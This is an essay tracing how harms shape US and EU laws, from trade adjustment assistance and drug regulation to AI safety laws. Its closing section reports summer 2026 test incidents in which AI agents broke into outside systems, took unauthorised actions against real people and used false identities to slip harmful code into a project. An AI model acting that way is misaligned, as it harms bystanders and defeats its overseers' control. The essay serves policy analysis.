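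The length of the studies explains part of the disagreement. Retraining lowers a worker's income at first, and any gain comes later. The study by Schochet and colleagues ended after four years, when the gap between the two groups was still narrowing. Many of its trainees also finished training during the recession that began in late 2007, whereas most of the comparison workers had gone back to work earlier.

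The results also depend on the comparison group. Only about half of the eligible workers took part, and those with the worst prospects may have been the most likely to sign up. When Schochet and colleagues compared participants only with people who had used up their unemployment insurance, they found higher employment among participants and no difference in earnings. Hyman's method handles this self-selection better because workers could not choose their investigator. But it measures the effect on borderline cases, which a lenient investigator would approve and a strict one would reject, and its sample is largely stand-alone plants in the 24 states that shared their data. Approval probably helped workers for several years, but not permanently.

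### How the programme ended

Congress usually renewed Trade Adjustment Assistance together with laws that expanded trade. The last renewal, in 2015, had an end date and accompanied a law that made it easier for the president to conclude trade agreements. Benefits shrank in July 2021, and from July 1, 2022, the Labor Department could not approve new groups of workers. The House twice passed an extension as part of a larger bill, but neither extension became law.

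Petitions for Trade Adjustment Assistance kept arriving after the program's termination. By March 2025 there were 1,147, covering 192,296 workers, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers (TAA) Program Impacts of Program Termination* (2025). Officials had no power to investigate them. In September 2026 the department was still refusing new petitions.

One likely reason for the lapse is that the original bargain no longer applied. The president's special negotiating authority expired in 2021, and with no major trade deal to pass, nobody needed to win union support for one. Representative Linda Sánchez introduced a bill to revive the programme in March 2026. The Independent Media Institute's *Why Congress Needs to Bring Back Trade Adjustment Assistance* (2026), an opinion article in favour of the bill, said it was likely to struggle in a Congress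 divided over trade.

### Plant closures and the WARN Act

Factory closures in the 1970s and 1980s led Congress to pass the Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act of 1988. It requires employers with at least 100 workers to give 60 days' notice of a plant closing or mass layoff. An employer that fails to give notice can owe each worker up to 60 days' pay and benefits. The duty applies whether the cause is automation, imports or a recession, with exceptions for events the employer could not foresee.

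Bills requiring employers to give notice of plant closings and layoffs had been before Congress since the 1970s, and the House narrowly defeated one in 1985. In 1988 President Reagan vetoed a trade bill partly because it required such notice. Congress then passed the requirement as a separate bill by large majorities, and Reagan let it become law without his signature a few months before a presidential election.

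The Act gives workers time to look for another job but no power to prevent the closure. In that respect it resembles the notification convention that followed Chernobyl. Lawmakers in several states have since tried to adapt layoff notices to AI.

### Chinese imports, votes and tariffs

Imports from China grew rapidly in the 1990s and 2000s. In *The China Syndrome* (2013), the economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson measured the effect on American workers. They divided the country into 722 local labour markets and compared those whose industries competed with Chinese goods to those whose industries did not. To separate the effects of China's growing capacity from those of changes in American demand, they used the growth of Chinese exports to other rich countries.

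"The China Syndrome", a 2013 paper by David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson, attributed about a quarter of the fall in American manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2007 to Chinese competition. For every extra $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker over a decade, annual household wage income fell by about $549 per working-age adult. Government payments rose by only about $58 per person. Trade Adjustment Assistance, the programme Congress had designed for workers hurt by trade, accounted for 23 cents of that. Hyman cites later work by Autor and colleagues showing that these workers turned to disability insurance much more than to Trade Adjustment Assistance.

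Compensation was the official response to job losses from trade, but most affected workers received very little. Several studies connect the losses to later politics. James Feigenbaum and Andrew Hall found in 2015 that members of Congress from districts with more Chinese competition voted for more protection on trade bills but did not change their votes on other subjects. In *Importing Political Polarization?* (2020), Autor, Dorn, Hanson and Kaveh Majlesi found that harder-hit counties moved towards Republican presidential candidates between 2000 and 2016. They described their evidence of a political realignment as "strong though not definitive".

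Donald Trump campaigned in 2016 on bringing back factory jobs, and in 2018 and 2019 put tariffs on most imports from China and on steel and aluminium from many countries. President Biden kept most of the tariffs on China. Unlike retraining programmes, these tariffs restricted the imports that had caused the job losses.

The other checks give the causal claim weaker support. The worst job losses came roughly a decade before the tariffs, and the administration's official reasons were different. It justified the China tariffs by China's treatment of American technology, and the metal tariffs by national security. In July 2026 it announced new tariffs on 60 countries on the basis of forced labour laws (Datoc, 2026, *Trump reimposes new tariffs on 60 countries based on forced labor laws*). It needed another legal basis because a temporary set of tariffs was about to expire.

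Presidents could impose tariffs without a new law from Congress. The Trade Expansion Act of 1962 let them tax imports on national security grounds, and the Trade Act of 1974 gave them the power later used for the China tariffs. The same laws created and widened Trade Adjustment Assistance, so Congress offered displaced workers compensation while leaving presidents the means to restrict trade later. After Democrats won Congress in the November 2026 elections, LeClercq (2026) argued in *Democrats won Congress. Now they must win back trade policy* that taking back the power over tariffs would not be enough.

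The tariffs also seem to have won votes without restoring jobs. Autor, Dorn, Hanson and Anne Beck reported in 2024 that the tariffs of 2018 and 2019 had not raised employment in the industries they protected, and that other countries' retaliation had reduced employment, mainly in farming. Yet people in areas where the protected industries were concentrated became more likely to vote for Trump in 2020. Politicians may therefore have a reason to keep a limit even if it does little for the workers it is meant to help.

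### Port automation

Some American workers have won limits on machines through their contracts. Dockworkers are the best-known case, because a strike by relatively few of them can stop much of the country's trade.

In the first major contract on mechanization, however, a union gave up many of its work rules in exchange for compensation. Until 1960 the West Coast dockworkers' union enforced rules on how many people had to work on each job and how much cargo they could lift at once. In that year's Mechanization and Modernization Agreement, it let employers drop many of these rules and bring in new equipment. In return, the employers paid about $5 million a year into a fund for early retirement and guaranteed earnings, and promised not to lay off registered dockworkers because of the machines. A year earlier, workers at the meatpacking firm Armour had tried to secure compensation through a retraining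 fund.

A different union, on the East and Gulf coasts, kept its limits on automation. Its members went on strike for three days in October 2024, and automation was one of the main issues. In December, Trump, then president-elect, publicly sided with the union. The contract its members ratified in February 2025, which runs until 2030, keeps a ban on fully automated equipment and requires job protections when employers introduce partly automated machinery.

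Few other workers could do the same. Only about 6 percent of private-sector employees in the United States belong to a union, and most of those have less bargaining power than workers who can shut down a port. A contract also binds only the employers who sign it, and the union has to win the limits again when the contract expires.

### How far the pattern holds

The American record on machines since 1960 fits the claim that job losses lead to compensation and seldom to limits on the technology. The 1962 training law, the commission's proposals and the WARN Act all left employers free to automate. But unions rarely asked Congress for anything beyond money and training, so the record is better evidence of how lawmakers respond to those requests than of what they would do under strong pressure to stop a technology.

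In trade, job losses can contribute to import limits when compensation for workers fails and the government can easily intervene at the border. Customs officers can tax a shipment when it arrives, and the foreign manufacturer has no vote. An employer who installs a machine, however, is usually a local business with allies in the legislature, and its customers may like the lower prices. Legislators sometimes defend jobs with arguments about safety, so a count of laws that openly protect jobs will miss some restrictions meant to protect them.

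The pattern may also be weaker outside the United States. German employers with more than 20 staff must consult the works council, which employees elect, before introducing fundamentally new working methods. The council can negotiate compensation for workers who lose out but usually cannot veto the change.

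## How far does the harm behind a law decide what the law says?

Most American laws that followed accidents set safety standards, and most that followed job losses paid or retrained workers. The harms themselves may explain the difference, and so may the people who had a bill ready or stood to gain from one.

### From injury to text

Legislators usually start with the people who can show that something hurt them. After a mine explosion, officials can name the dead and know what killed them. A clerk who lost a job to software has more trouble proving the cause, because the employer may also have lost customers and closed an office that year. To help the clerk, lawmakers have to write an eligibility test, as they did for Trade Adjustment Assistance, and much of the law is then about who qualifies for money. A rule on gas in mines needs no such test because it protects everyone who goes underground,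 including people who haven't been hurt.

The harm also affects who writes the law. Congress sends bills to committees by subject, so a bill about unemployed workers usually goes to members who oversee employment programmes, and a bill about poisonous medicine to those who oversee the FDA. These members know what their agencies can do and tend to write bills that rely on it. Agency officials often draft clauses for them. An office that runs training schemes employs no toxicologists, so a bill written around that office is unlikely to require safety tests.

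Legislators then choose among remedies that specialists have already worked out, as in Kingdon's model. A bill's sponsors still have to explain why its remedy would address the harm, and their explanation depends on what people think caused the harm.

### Causal stories

In "Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas" (Political Science Quarterly, 1989), the political scientist Deborah Stone sorted explanations of what causes a problem into four types, according to whether people acted deliberately and whether they intended the result.

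An accidental cause, such as a hurricane, is nobody's doing. An intentional cause is a choice by someone who knew that harm would follow. The textbook chapter *Developing Causal Stories* gives the example of manufacturers who kept selling cigarettes after seeing evidence of the danger. An inadvertent cause is a deliberate act with an unforeseen result, such as a well-meant policy that backfires. A mechanical cause works through a machine, or through a person trained to act without using their own judgement, such as an official who applies a rule to the letter.

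Most harms have a long chain of causes, and campaigners choose which cause to talk about. According to course notes on Stone's article from the class *Science, Politics, & Environmental Policy*, that choice determines who is responsible and who bears the burden of reform.

Suppose a call centre replaces 300 people with software. If voters attribute the layoffs to technical progress, which nobody controls, the natural remedy is to help the people who lost their jobs. If they blame executives who wanted higher profits, a tax on the company or a limit on the software seems more appropriate. If they blame a tax code that happens to favour equipment over wages, Congress can amend the code. The automation commission of 1966 blamed nobody for technical progress and proposed help for displaced workers.

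The popular explanation for a harm does not determine the policy response. *Measles, Media and Memory* traces how two American newspapers explained measles after a vaccine became available. They first presented the disease as an accident of nature, then blamed parents who did not understand vaccination and officials who cut budgets, and finally blamed people who deliberately spread misinformation. Stone associated inadvertent causes with liberals and intentional causes with conservatives, so by that measure the coverage became more conservative. Vaccination policy moved in the opposite direction, as the federal role grew and local authorities gained more power to require vaccination.

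### Typical laws compared

The table describes a typical law of each kind, based on the mostly American cases from the Triangle fire to Trade Adjustment Assistance.

| | Law driven by labour displacement | Law driven by accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Regulated party | Often nobody, since the government pays; sometimes the employer | The company that makes the product or runs the site |
| Moment of action | After a layoff, or shortly before it | During production or use, and occasionally before sale |
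| Instrument | Benefits, training, advance notice | Standards, inspection, incident reports, fines |
| Responsible agency | A labour department and local employment offices | A technical regulator, such as a drug agency or mine inspectorate |
| Beneficiary | Workers who can show that their job loss qualifies | Anyone the product or site might hurt |
| Measure of success | New jobs and earnings | Fewer deaths, injuries and incidents |

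Some laws combine the two columns. The 1969 coal mine law paid benefits to sick miners, and tariffs restrict imports to protect jobs.

The last row shows how little the two kinds of law overlap. A retraining programme could find every displaced worker a better job while the machines that replaced them remained dangerous, and a mine safety law could end fatal accidents even as owners replaced most of the miners with machines. Each law would have met its own goal, and officials would have little reason to consider the other harm.

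### *The Jungle* and the laws of 1906

Upton Sinclair wrote *The Jungle* to expose the treatment of immigrant workers in Chicago's meatpacking plants. According to *About The Jungle*, a socialist newspaper serialised the novel in 1905, and a commercial publisher published it as a book in February 1906. Readers were more disturbed by what went into the meat than by how the workers were treated. Sinclair wrote that he had aimed at the public's heart, and "by accident I hit it in the stomach".

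On June 30, 1906, President Theodore Roosevelt signed two laws. According to The New Atlantis, the Meat Inspection Act required officials to inspect animals before slaughter and meat after processing, and created a new labelling system. The Pure Food and Drug Act banned adulterated and mislabelled food and medicine. Neither law dealt with plant workers' wages, hours or injuries.

The novel probably influenced the meat law more than the food law. Legislators had introduced hundreds of food bills in Congress since 1879, and the Senate passed the pure food bill the month the book came out. The book may have helped that bill pass the House, but it can hardly have inspired the text. But Senator Albert Beveridge of Indiana wrote the meat bill with the Department of Agriculture after the uproar over the book began. Roosevelt sent two investigators to Chicago, and they confirmed that the plants were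 filthy.

Several things made it easier to write a law for consumers than for workers. Almost every voter ate meat, while many packing workers were recent immigrants who could not vote. The Department of Agriculture already inspected some meat under an 1891 law. Congress also had clear power over meat that crossed state lines, but the courts largely left factory working conditions to the states.

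The industry influenced the details. Beveridge wanted the packers to pay for the inspections and put dates on their cans. The House Committee on Agriculture rewrote the bill on terms more favorable to the packers, and under the final law, taxpayers paid for the inspections and cans didn't need dates. The largest companies could accept that version, partly because a federal stamp helped them sell meat abroad.

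The meat law that followed *The Jungle* addressed the harm that frightened most readers, though it is often cited as a law that missed its target. It missed Sinclair's target because a writer who publicises several harms at once can't choose which one the public will react to.

### Thalidomide and the 1962 drug law

Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee, who chaired the Senate's antitrust subcommittee, opened hearings on the drug industry in 1959. The hearings began with patents and high prices, as FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations* recounts. He also believed that extravagant advertising misled patients. The resulting bill would have made companies license their patented drugs to competitors after three years. Too few senators supported it, according to *Orphans in the Market*, a history of policy on drugs for rare diseases.

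In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company asked the FDA for permission to sell thalidomide, a sedative that doctors in other countries also gave to pregnant women for morning sickness. Frances Kelsey, the FDA medical officer reviewing the application, refused because the company had too little evidence of safety. By late 1961 foreign health officials had linked the drug to severe birth defects, which eventually affected thousands of children. Merrell had meanwhile supplied it to about 1,200 American doctors, who gave it to nearly 20,000 patients. The FDA linked the drug to birth defects in 17 children born in the United States.

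Kefauver then reintroduced the bill with new clauses that FDA officials had drafted to prevent a similar disaster. According to the FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development*, both houses passed it unanimously on October 2, 1962.

Parts of the law fit the thalidomide case closely. Before 1962, a company could start selling a drug if the FDA did not object within 60 days. The new law made companies wait for approval. Companies could also send experimental drugs to any qualified doctor before 1962, as long as the drugs were labelled as experimental. The law put trials of these drugs under FDA supervision and, with some exceptions, required patients' consent.

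Other parts of the law reflected Kefauver's original concerns. Congress moved control of prescription drug advertising to the FDA from the Federal Trade Commission, which had fought in 1938 to keep it. It also tried to stop companies from selling generic drugs at high prices under new trade names. But the final law left out the price controls and most of the measures to increase competition.

The best-known requirement, that a company prove its drug works, does not fit the disaster well. Thalidomide was an effective sedative, but it damaged unborn children. A law that addressed only that damage might have required tests on pregnant animals. According to an FDA history, the argument that connected the requirement to the disaster was that "no drug is truly safe unless it is also effective".

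Officials had used a narrower version of this argument before. If a deadly disease already had an effective treatment, they expected the maker of a new drug for it to prove that the drug worked, because a patient who took an ineffective one could die. The 1962 law required this proof for every new drug. It addressed a real problem, since a later review found that about a third of the drugs approved between 1938 and 1962 were ineffective.

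An article from the libertarian Cato Institute quotes two drug researchers who believed that the 1962 rules would not have kept thalidomide off the American market. Kelsey had already held the drug back under the old rules.

According to the FDA's *Drugs and Foods Under the 1938 Act and Its Amendments*, much of the law came from Kefauver's hearings, and the disaster compelled Congress to pass it. The disaster probably also affected which of Kefauver's proposals survived. Sponsors could present proof of effectiveness as a form of safety, but they could not easily present cheaper drugs as protection against birth defects. Herder (2023), in *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency*, warns that a focus on one notorious drug can hide the longer history of the agency behind a reform.

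### Bootleggers and Baptists

People who want to protect jobs have a reason to ask for safety rules, because a safety rule can limit a machine without mentioning employment. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), the economist Bruce Yandle described how groups with different motives can support the same law. His example was laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support them on moral grounds, while bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because their legal competitors have to close.

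The two groups need not cooperate. Politicians can give the Baptists' reasons in public and still benefit from the bootleggers' support. Yandle argued that businesses and unions look to regulators to shield them from rivals, new technology and anything else that threatens their profits or jobs. A carefully written rule can provide this protection while voters believe it serves only the public interest. Such rules are hard to repeal because both groups will defend them.

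The economic interest behind a rule may show in its details. A requirement for two people on every train protects jobs more reliably than a limit on accidents, which a company might meet with better equipment. But Yandle also observed that regulators prefer simple, uniform rules because they are easier to enforce, so a staffing requirement doesn't prove that a rule is meant to protect jobs.

The theory is easy to apply too widely. Nearly every regulation benefits somebody, and people who gain from a rule may sincerely believe in it. Railway workers who ask for larger crews want to keep their jobs, but they are also the people most likely to be in a train crash.

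### Railway crews

Full-crew laws set a minimum number of workers on a train. Arkansas passed one in 1907 that required six people on many freight trains, including a fireman to tend the boiler. Railway unions defended such laws as safety measures. The companies complained that they were paying people who had nothing to do, especially after diesel engines replaced steam. In 1968 the US Supreme Court upheld the Arkansas requirements and left the safety question to the legislature.

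New technology nevertheless reduced the usual train crew from about five in the 1960s to two by the end of the 1990s, according to METRO Magazine's *FRA Proposed Rule Looks to Enhance Train Safety, Codify Train Crew Size*. The dispute then shifted to whether one person would be enough.

In July 2013 a parked oil train with a one-person crew rolled away and killed 47 people in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. Three years later the Federal Railroad Administration proposed requiring at least two crew members on most American trains. The rail union SMART welcomed the proposal and cited the agency's comparison of Lac-Mégantic with a derailment at Casselton, North Dakota, where the train had a crew of three. Two accidents are weak evidence, and the agency acknowledged it had no conclusive statistics on whether one-person crews were less safe.

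In 2019 the Federal Railroad Administration withdrew the proposal after concluding that railways were safe without a staffing rule and that one could obstruct innovation, as *Federal Railroad Administration nixes proposed crew size mandate* reported. It reversed its position again under President Biden. Its final rule of April 2024, *Train Crew Size Safety Requirements*, requires at least two crew members, with exceptions for one-person operations that pose no significant safety risk.

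The largest railways have since asked the Trump administration to repeal the rule, calling it "an unsubstantiated mandate" in a filing, according to FreightWaves' *Railroads want feds to scrap 2-person train crew rule*. Progressive Railroading's *GOP takes another whack at FRA's train-crew rule* (2025) reports that in September 2025 Representative Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, introduced a bill to nullify it. But a divided federal appeals court upheld the rule and found the safety reasons for it adequate, according to Law360's *Split 11th Circ. Upholds FRA's Train Crew Size Rule*.

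The Lac-Mégantic disaster was equally well known in 2016, 2019 and 2024, but the agency's position changed with the administration. Susan Dudley, who once ran the White House office that reviews regulations, found a similar pattern in other areas. She concludes in *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018) that alliances of the kind Yandle described form under every administration, but that the moral arguments that succeed vary a lot from one to the next.

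Another accident shows that lawmakers can propose a staffing rule in response to a harm with a different cause. In February 2023 a freight train derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, and released hazardous chemicals. Investigators traced the derailment to an overheated wheel bearing, according to Progressive Railroading's *Rail safety a top concern at House subcommittee hearing*. The train had three people on board, but the rail safety bill that senators introduced afterwards still included a two-person minimum, along with measures on bearings and hazardous cargo. That Congress did not pass it, and free-market groups were campaigning against the Railway Safety Act again in 2026.

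Officials sometimes openly give both safety and jobs as reasons for a rule. In July 2026 the Trump administration proposed stricter English requirements for Mexican train crews who cross the border. Funk (2026), in *Trump administration pushes tougher English rules for Mexican train crews crossing*, reports that the administration wanted crews to understand safety information and wanted to protect American jobs. Two major rail unions praised the proposal.

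### Driverless trucks

The Teamsters, a union that represents truck drivers, have tried to get a similar staffing rule for self-driving trucks. In 2023 the California legislature passed a bill that would have required a trained human operator in every autonomous vehicle weighing over 10,000 pounds. Supporters mostly argued that driverless heavy trucks were dangerous, but the bill also ordered a report on how the technology affected public safety and employment in trucking. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, saying the state's Department of Motor Vehicles already had the power to regulate these trucks. He vetoed a similar bill in 2024.

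In April 2026 California began to allow tests of autonomous trucks on public roads. The company Kodiak received the first permit in August, according to Herger's *US Drivers’ Union Sues California DMV About Autonomous Truck Regulation* (2026). The new rules also let companies apply to put driverless heavy trucks into ordinary service, according to CBS News' *Teamsters sue California DMV over driverless truck rules*.

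The California Teamsters union sued the state over its self-driving truck rules on August 5, 2026. *The California Teamsters union is suing the state over self-driving trucks* (Bonk, 2026) reports that the union estimates about 400,000 people could eventually lose their jobs because of the rules. In an opinion article, *Teamsters built union on innovation but now they’re suing to stop it* (2026), the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls the suit obstructionist and points out that the union adapted to earlier changes in transport.

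Newsom's term ends in January 2027. The next governor will have to weigh the union's concerns against a priority of the technology industry (DiFeliciantonio, 2026, *Teamsters sue California over self-driving truck rules*). Other states face similar disputes as they write their own rules (Chenoweth, 2026, *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules*).

The truck bills came mainly from workers who feared for their jobs, but they belong in the accident column of the table because they would have regulated the vehicle's operator, applied while the truck was on the road and relied on a technical agency for enforcement. Anyone counting laws by their stated purpose would record them as safety measures.

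### How strong is the link?

The harm behind a law limits what legislators can plausibly propose. Retraining workers would not have addressed the harm from thalidomide, and inspecting medicines would not help people who lose their jobs when a factory closes. The harm is therefore a fairly good guide to the general kind of law that follows, but a much poorer guide to its specific provisions, because most harms have several possible remedies.

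Prepared drafts have the most influence when a committee or agency already supports them and sponsors can describe them as protection against the harm in the news. The description can be loose, as it was for the 1962 requirement that drugs work, but it has to be believable. Kefauver's price controls did not meet that condition, even though they were the bill's original purpose.

Organised groups have more room to shape a law when the evidence does not show which rule the harm calls for. The Lac-Mégantic rail accident could support a rule on crew size, brakes or parked trains, and the unions were still asking for larger crews long after most people had stopped thinking about it. Such groups do less well when an equally organised opponent has a sympathetic official on its side. The Teamsters twice won over the California legislature, but the same governor blocked them each time.

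These cases can't show how often a law departs from the harm behind it. Historians and economists retell *The Jungle* and thalidomide partly because a law that doesn't match the harm is surprising, which makes a more interesting story than a law that does.

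## What have AI safety incidents and warnings led lawmakers to do?

By December 2026, California, New York, Illinois and the European Union had all passed laws on catastrophic risk from AI, although no AI catastrophe had happened. Other laws followed the deaths of teenagers who had confided in chatbots. The incidents of summer 2026, in which models being tested attacked outsiders' computer systems, came too late to influence any of these laws. Members of Congress responded to those incidents with a burst of bills, but none had become law by early December.

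### Chatbots and teenage suicide

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot from Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, had talked to ChatGPT about suicide before his death, and his parents sued OpenAI in August 2025.

California's SB 243 is the best-known law to follow these cases. It applies to companion chatbots, which hold humanlike conversations and can keep up a relationship with a user over time. Companies that run them must have a procedure for responding when users express suicidal thoughts, such as referring them to a crisis line. If a company knows a user is a minor, it must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue.

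The timing supports the claim that Sewell's death prompted the bill. State Senator Steve Padilla introduced it in January 2025, three months after the lawsuit, and Garcia campaigned for it. The Raine case came too late to inspire the bill. It may have won the bill votes, but it did not make the text stricter overall. Before the final vote, legislators removed a ban on reward techniques that encourage heavy use and a requirement to report how often the chatbots themselves brought up suicide. Governor Newsom signed the bill in October 2025. He also vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept many companion chatbots away from children.

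New York has a similar law, which its attorney general enforces. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) warned companies that California's version might also expose them to class actions. In September 2025, Republican senators wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Character.AI and Alphabet to ask how the companies monitored their systems and checked users' ages. The SAFE KIDS Act, a federal bill from June 2026, would require protective design features and parental settings (Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, *Sens. Schiff, Curtis Unveil New Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Children*, 2026).

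Like the older accident laws, these measures involve named victims, an identifiable product and duties on the company that sells it. They regulate deployment, so a company could obey all of them and still lose control of a model in its own laboratory.

### Frontier laws without a disaster

The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021, more than a year and a half before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The proposal dealt mainly with risky uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants. In 2023 European lawmakers scrambled to make it cover generative models, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank study. They were responding to ChatGPT's launch and popularity rather than to any accident. They required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

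The Act became law in 2024. Its duties on general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and a year later the Commission gained the power to fine developers for breaking them.

California's SB 53 grew out of SB 1047, a bill that State Senator Scott Wiener got through the legislature in 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm and to be able to shut their models down. Governor Newsom vetoed it and asked a group of academics for advice. Their report, published in June 2025, favoured transparency and incident reporting, and Wiener expanded SB 53 along those lines. Newsom signed SB 53 that September, and it took effect in January 2026.

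New York's RAISE Act also lost its strongest clause, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The legislature passed the bill with this ban in June 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed it and brought the text close to California's. She signed the Act in December, and it takes effect in January 2027. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) reports that Illinois legislators passed a similar bill, SB 315, in the spring of 2026, shortly before a White House order on AI security and a draft federal bill.

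Expert warnings and fear of future harm were therefore enough to lead to new laws. But the governors of California and New York accepted disclosure requirements and refused stricter limits.

### The incidents of summer 2026

OpenAI had an early warning on June 27, when a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity by AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. The staff on call decided the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

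Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reported that an autonomous agent had carried out the whole intrusion. The company did not yet know whose agent it was. On July 21 OpenAI announced that its own agents were responsible. They ran on a public model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and a more powerful unreleased one. OpenAI had switched off some of the models' safety filters for the test. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, call this the first known autonomous cyber incident involving systems that the public could not yet use. In August OpenAI added that its agents had also entered other outside parties' systems, including those of a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs.

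Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had an incident of its own a few days after OpenAI's announcement. On July 28 its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system. They stopped the test within about an hour of the alert and then reviewed all 122 runs. In 10 of them, an agent had taken unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent used false identities to try to get harmful code into a public software project, but a human reviewer rejected it.

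AISI found no resulting real-world harm. It also pointed out that the agents had not escaped, because the testers had given them internet access on purpose and turned off the developers' filters. Some of the instructions were faulty and led the agents to believe that no permitted solution existed. AISI could not tell how far the main agent understood that it was dealing with real people. But some agents misbehaved even with correct instructions, and nobody had told them to deceive anyone.

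Anthropic and Meta disclosed incidents in the same period. LawAI (2026) grouped them with those at OpenAI and AISI as "containment failures", but they differed in kind. Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American (*AI agents went rogue again*) that the Anthropic and Meta tests were accidentally connected to the internet, whereas OpenAI's agents found their own way out. He thought the common fault was that nobody was watching the tests as they ran.

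The number of these incidents mattered more to politicians than the differences between them. Four organisations had reported trouble within weeks, though nobody had died and all of it had happened during testing.

### Did OpenAI have to report the breach?

OpenAI described the breach voluntarily and may have had no legal duty to do so. Arnold and Llerena compared the event with the definition of a "critical safety incident" that the California, New York and Illinois laws share. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, from a bodily injury up to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and none of the three applied.

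The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. The deception must occur outside a test designed to elicit it and must show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could argue about each condition. The agents got past OpenAI's restrictions, but outsiders did not know in July whether they had hidden what they were doing. OpenAI had designed the test to elicit hacking, though presumably not an attack on a real company. The catastrophe condition is the hardest to meet, since stealing the answers to a test is far less serious than causing mass death.

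The reporting rules for developers in these laws cover events that resemble the disaster the drafters imagined. The first prominent incident instead involved modest damage to a bystander, and one of the models responsible was still in internal deployment. Arnold and Llerena add that a developer often cannot know whether a model was deceptive until someone has investigated, and the report is supposed to start that investigation. Even when the state laws require a report, it needs to contain little more than a date and a short summary.

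They recommend that legislators require reports of unexpected behaviour and security failures even when nobody is hurt, and give regulators the power to investigate. They also want governments to see more of what companies do with unreleased models. Several bills in Congress would go some way towards this, though their sponsors began work on some of them before the breach.

### From the June draft to the FRONTIER Act

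On July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, members of the House introduced two bills on frontier models. The *AI Kill Switch Act*, drafted before the disclosure, would require developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported that penalties could reach $2 million a day for a company without a working switch and $20 million a day for one that ignored a shutdown order. A federal cybersecurity agency would decide which companies, models and incidents the bill covers.

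The FRONTIER Act, introduced the same day, has earlier origins. On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have required large developers to plan for risks before releasing new models and to report critical safety incidents. It would also have overridden state laws on model development for three years, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

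The July bill covered fewer subjects than the June draft but was stricter in places. Developers would have 72 hours to report an incident, down from 15 days, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The bill also counted a model's deception of its developer as a critical safety incident. The Future of Privacy Forum noted that the June draft had left this out.

Existing state laws explain both changes more simply than the breach does. The RAISE Act already set a 72-hour limit, and the state laws already covered deception. The file name of the bill summary from Trahan's office also includes the date July 21, the day OpenAI identified its models. Hugging Face had announced the breach only five days earlier, and a bill of this length is very unlikely to have been written by then.

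In its July form, the FRONTIER Act would rely heavily on private firms. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that the largest developers would each have to hire a verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department, which could see the developer's unredacted records at any time. A verification organisation that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce, who could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the Secretary could renew it only with fresh findings.

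The bill would make these orders the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. It would also prevent states from imposing new duties on frontier developers to be transparent about catastrophic risk, undergo outside audits or report incidents. Trahan's office named the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of what the clause targeted.

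The best evidence of an incident shaping a bill's text comes from August, when Representative Suhas Subramanyam, who already sponsored the FRONTIER Act, cited the Hugging Face breach in asking for new language on keeping models contained. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that Subramanyam wanted a committee to take up the bill in September. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records no action after the bill was referred to two committees on the day it was introduced.

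### Senate talks and rival drafts

*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 10 that senators from both parties might introduce a bill within a week. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, was negotiating with Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. A Reuters article disclosed the terms, citing Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person close to the talks.

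The senators were discussing a duty of care that would require developers to design their models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of an unsafe model, and the company could challenge the decision in court. The bill would also override state laws. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, identified the main dispute as who would run the safety tests. Cruz, who had the most control over the committee's agenda, had cancelled a session on legislation before the August recess, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety. That was therefore his priority at about the time of the breach.

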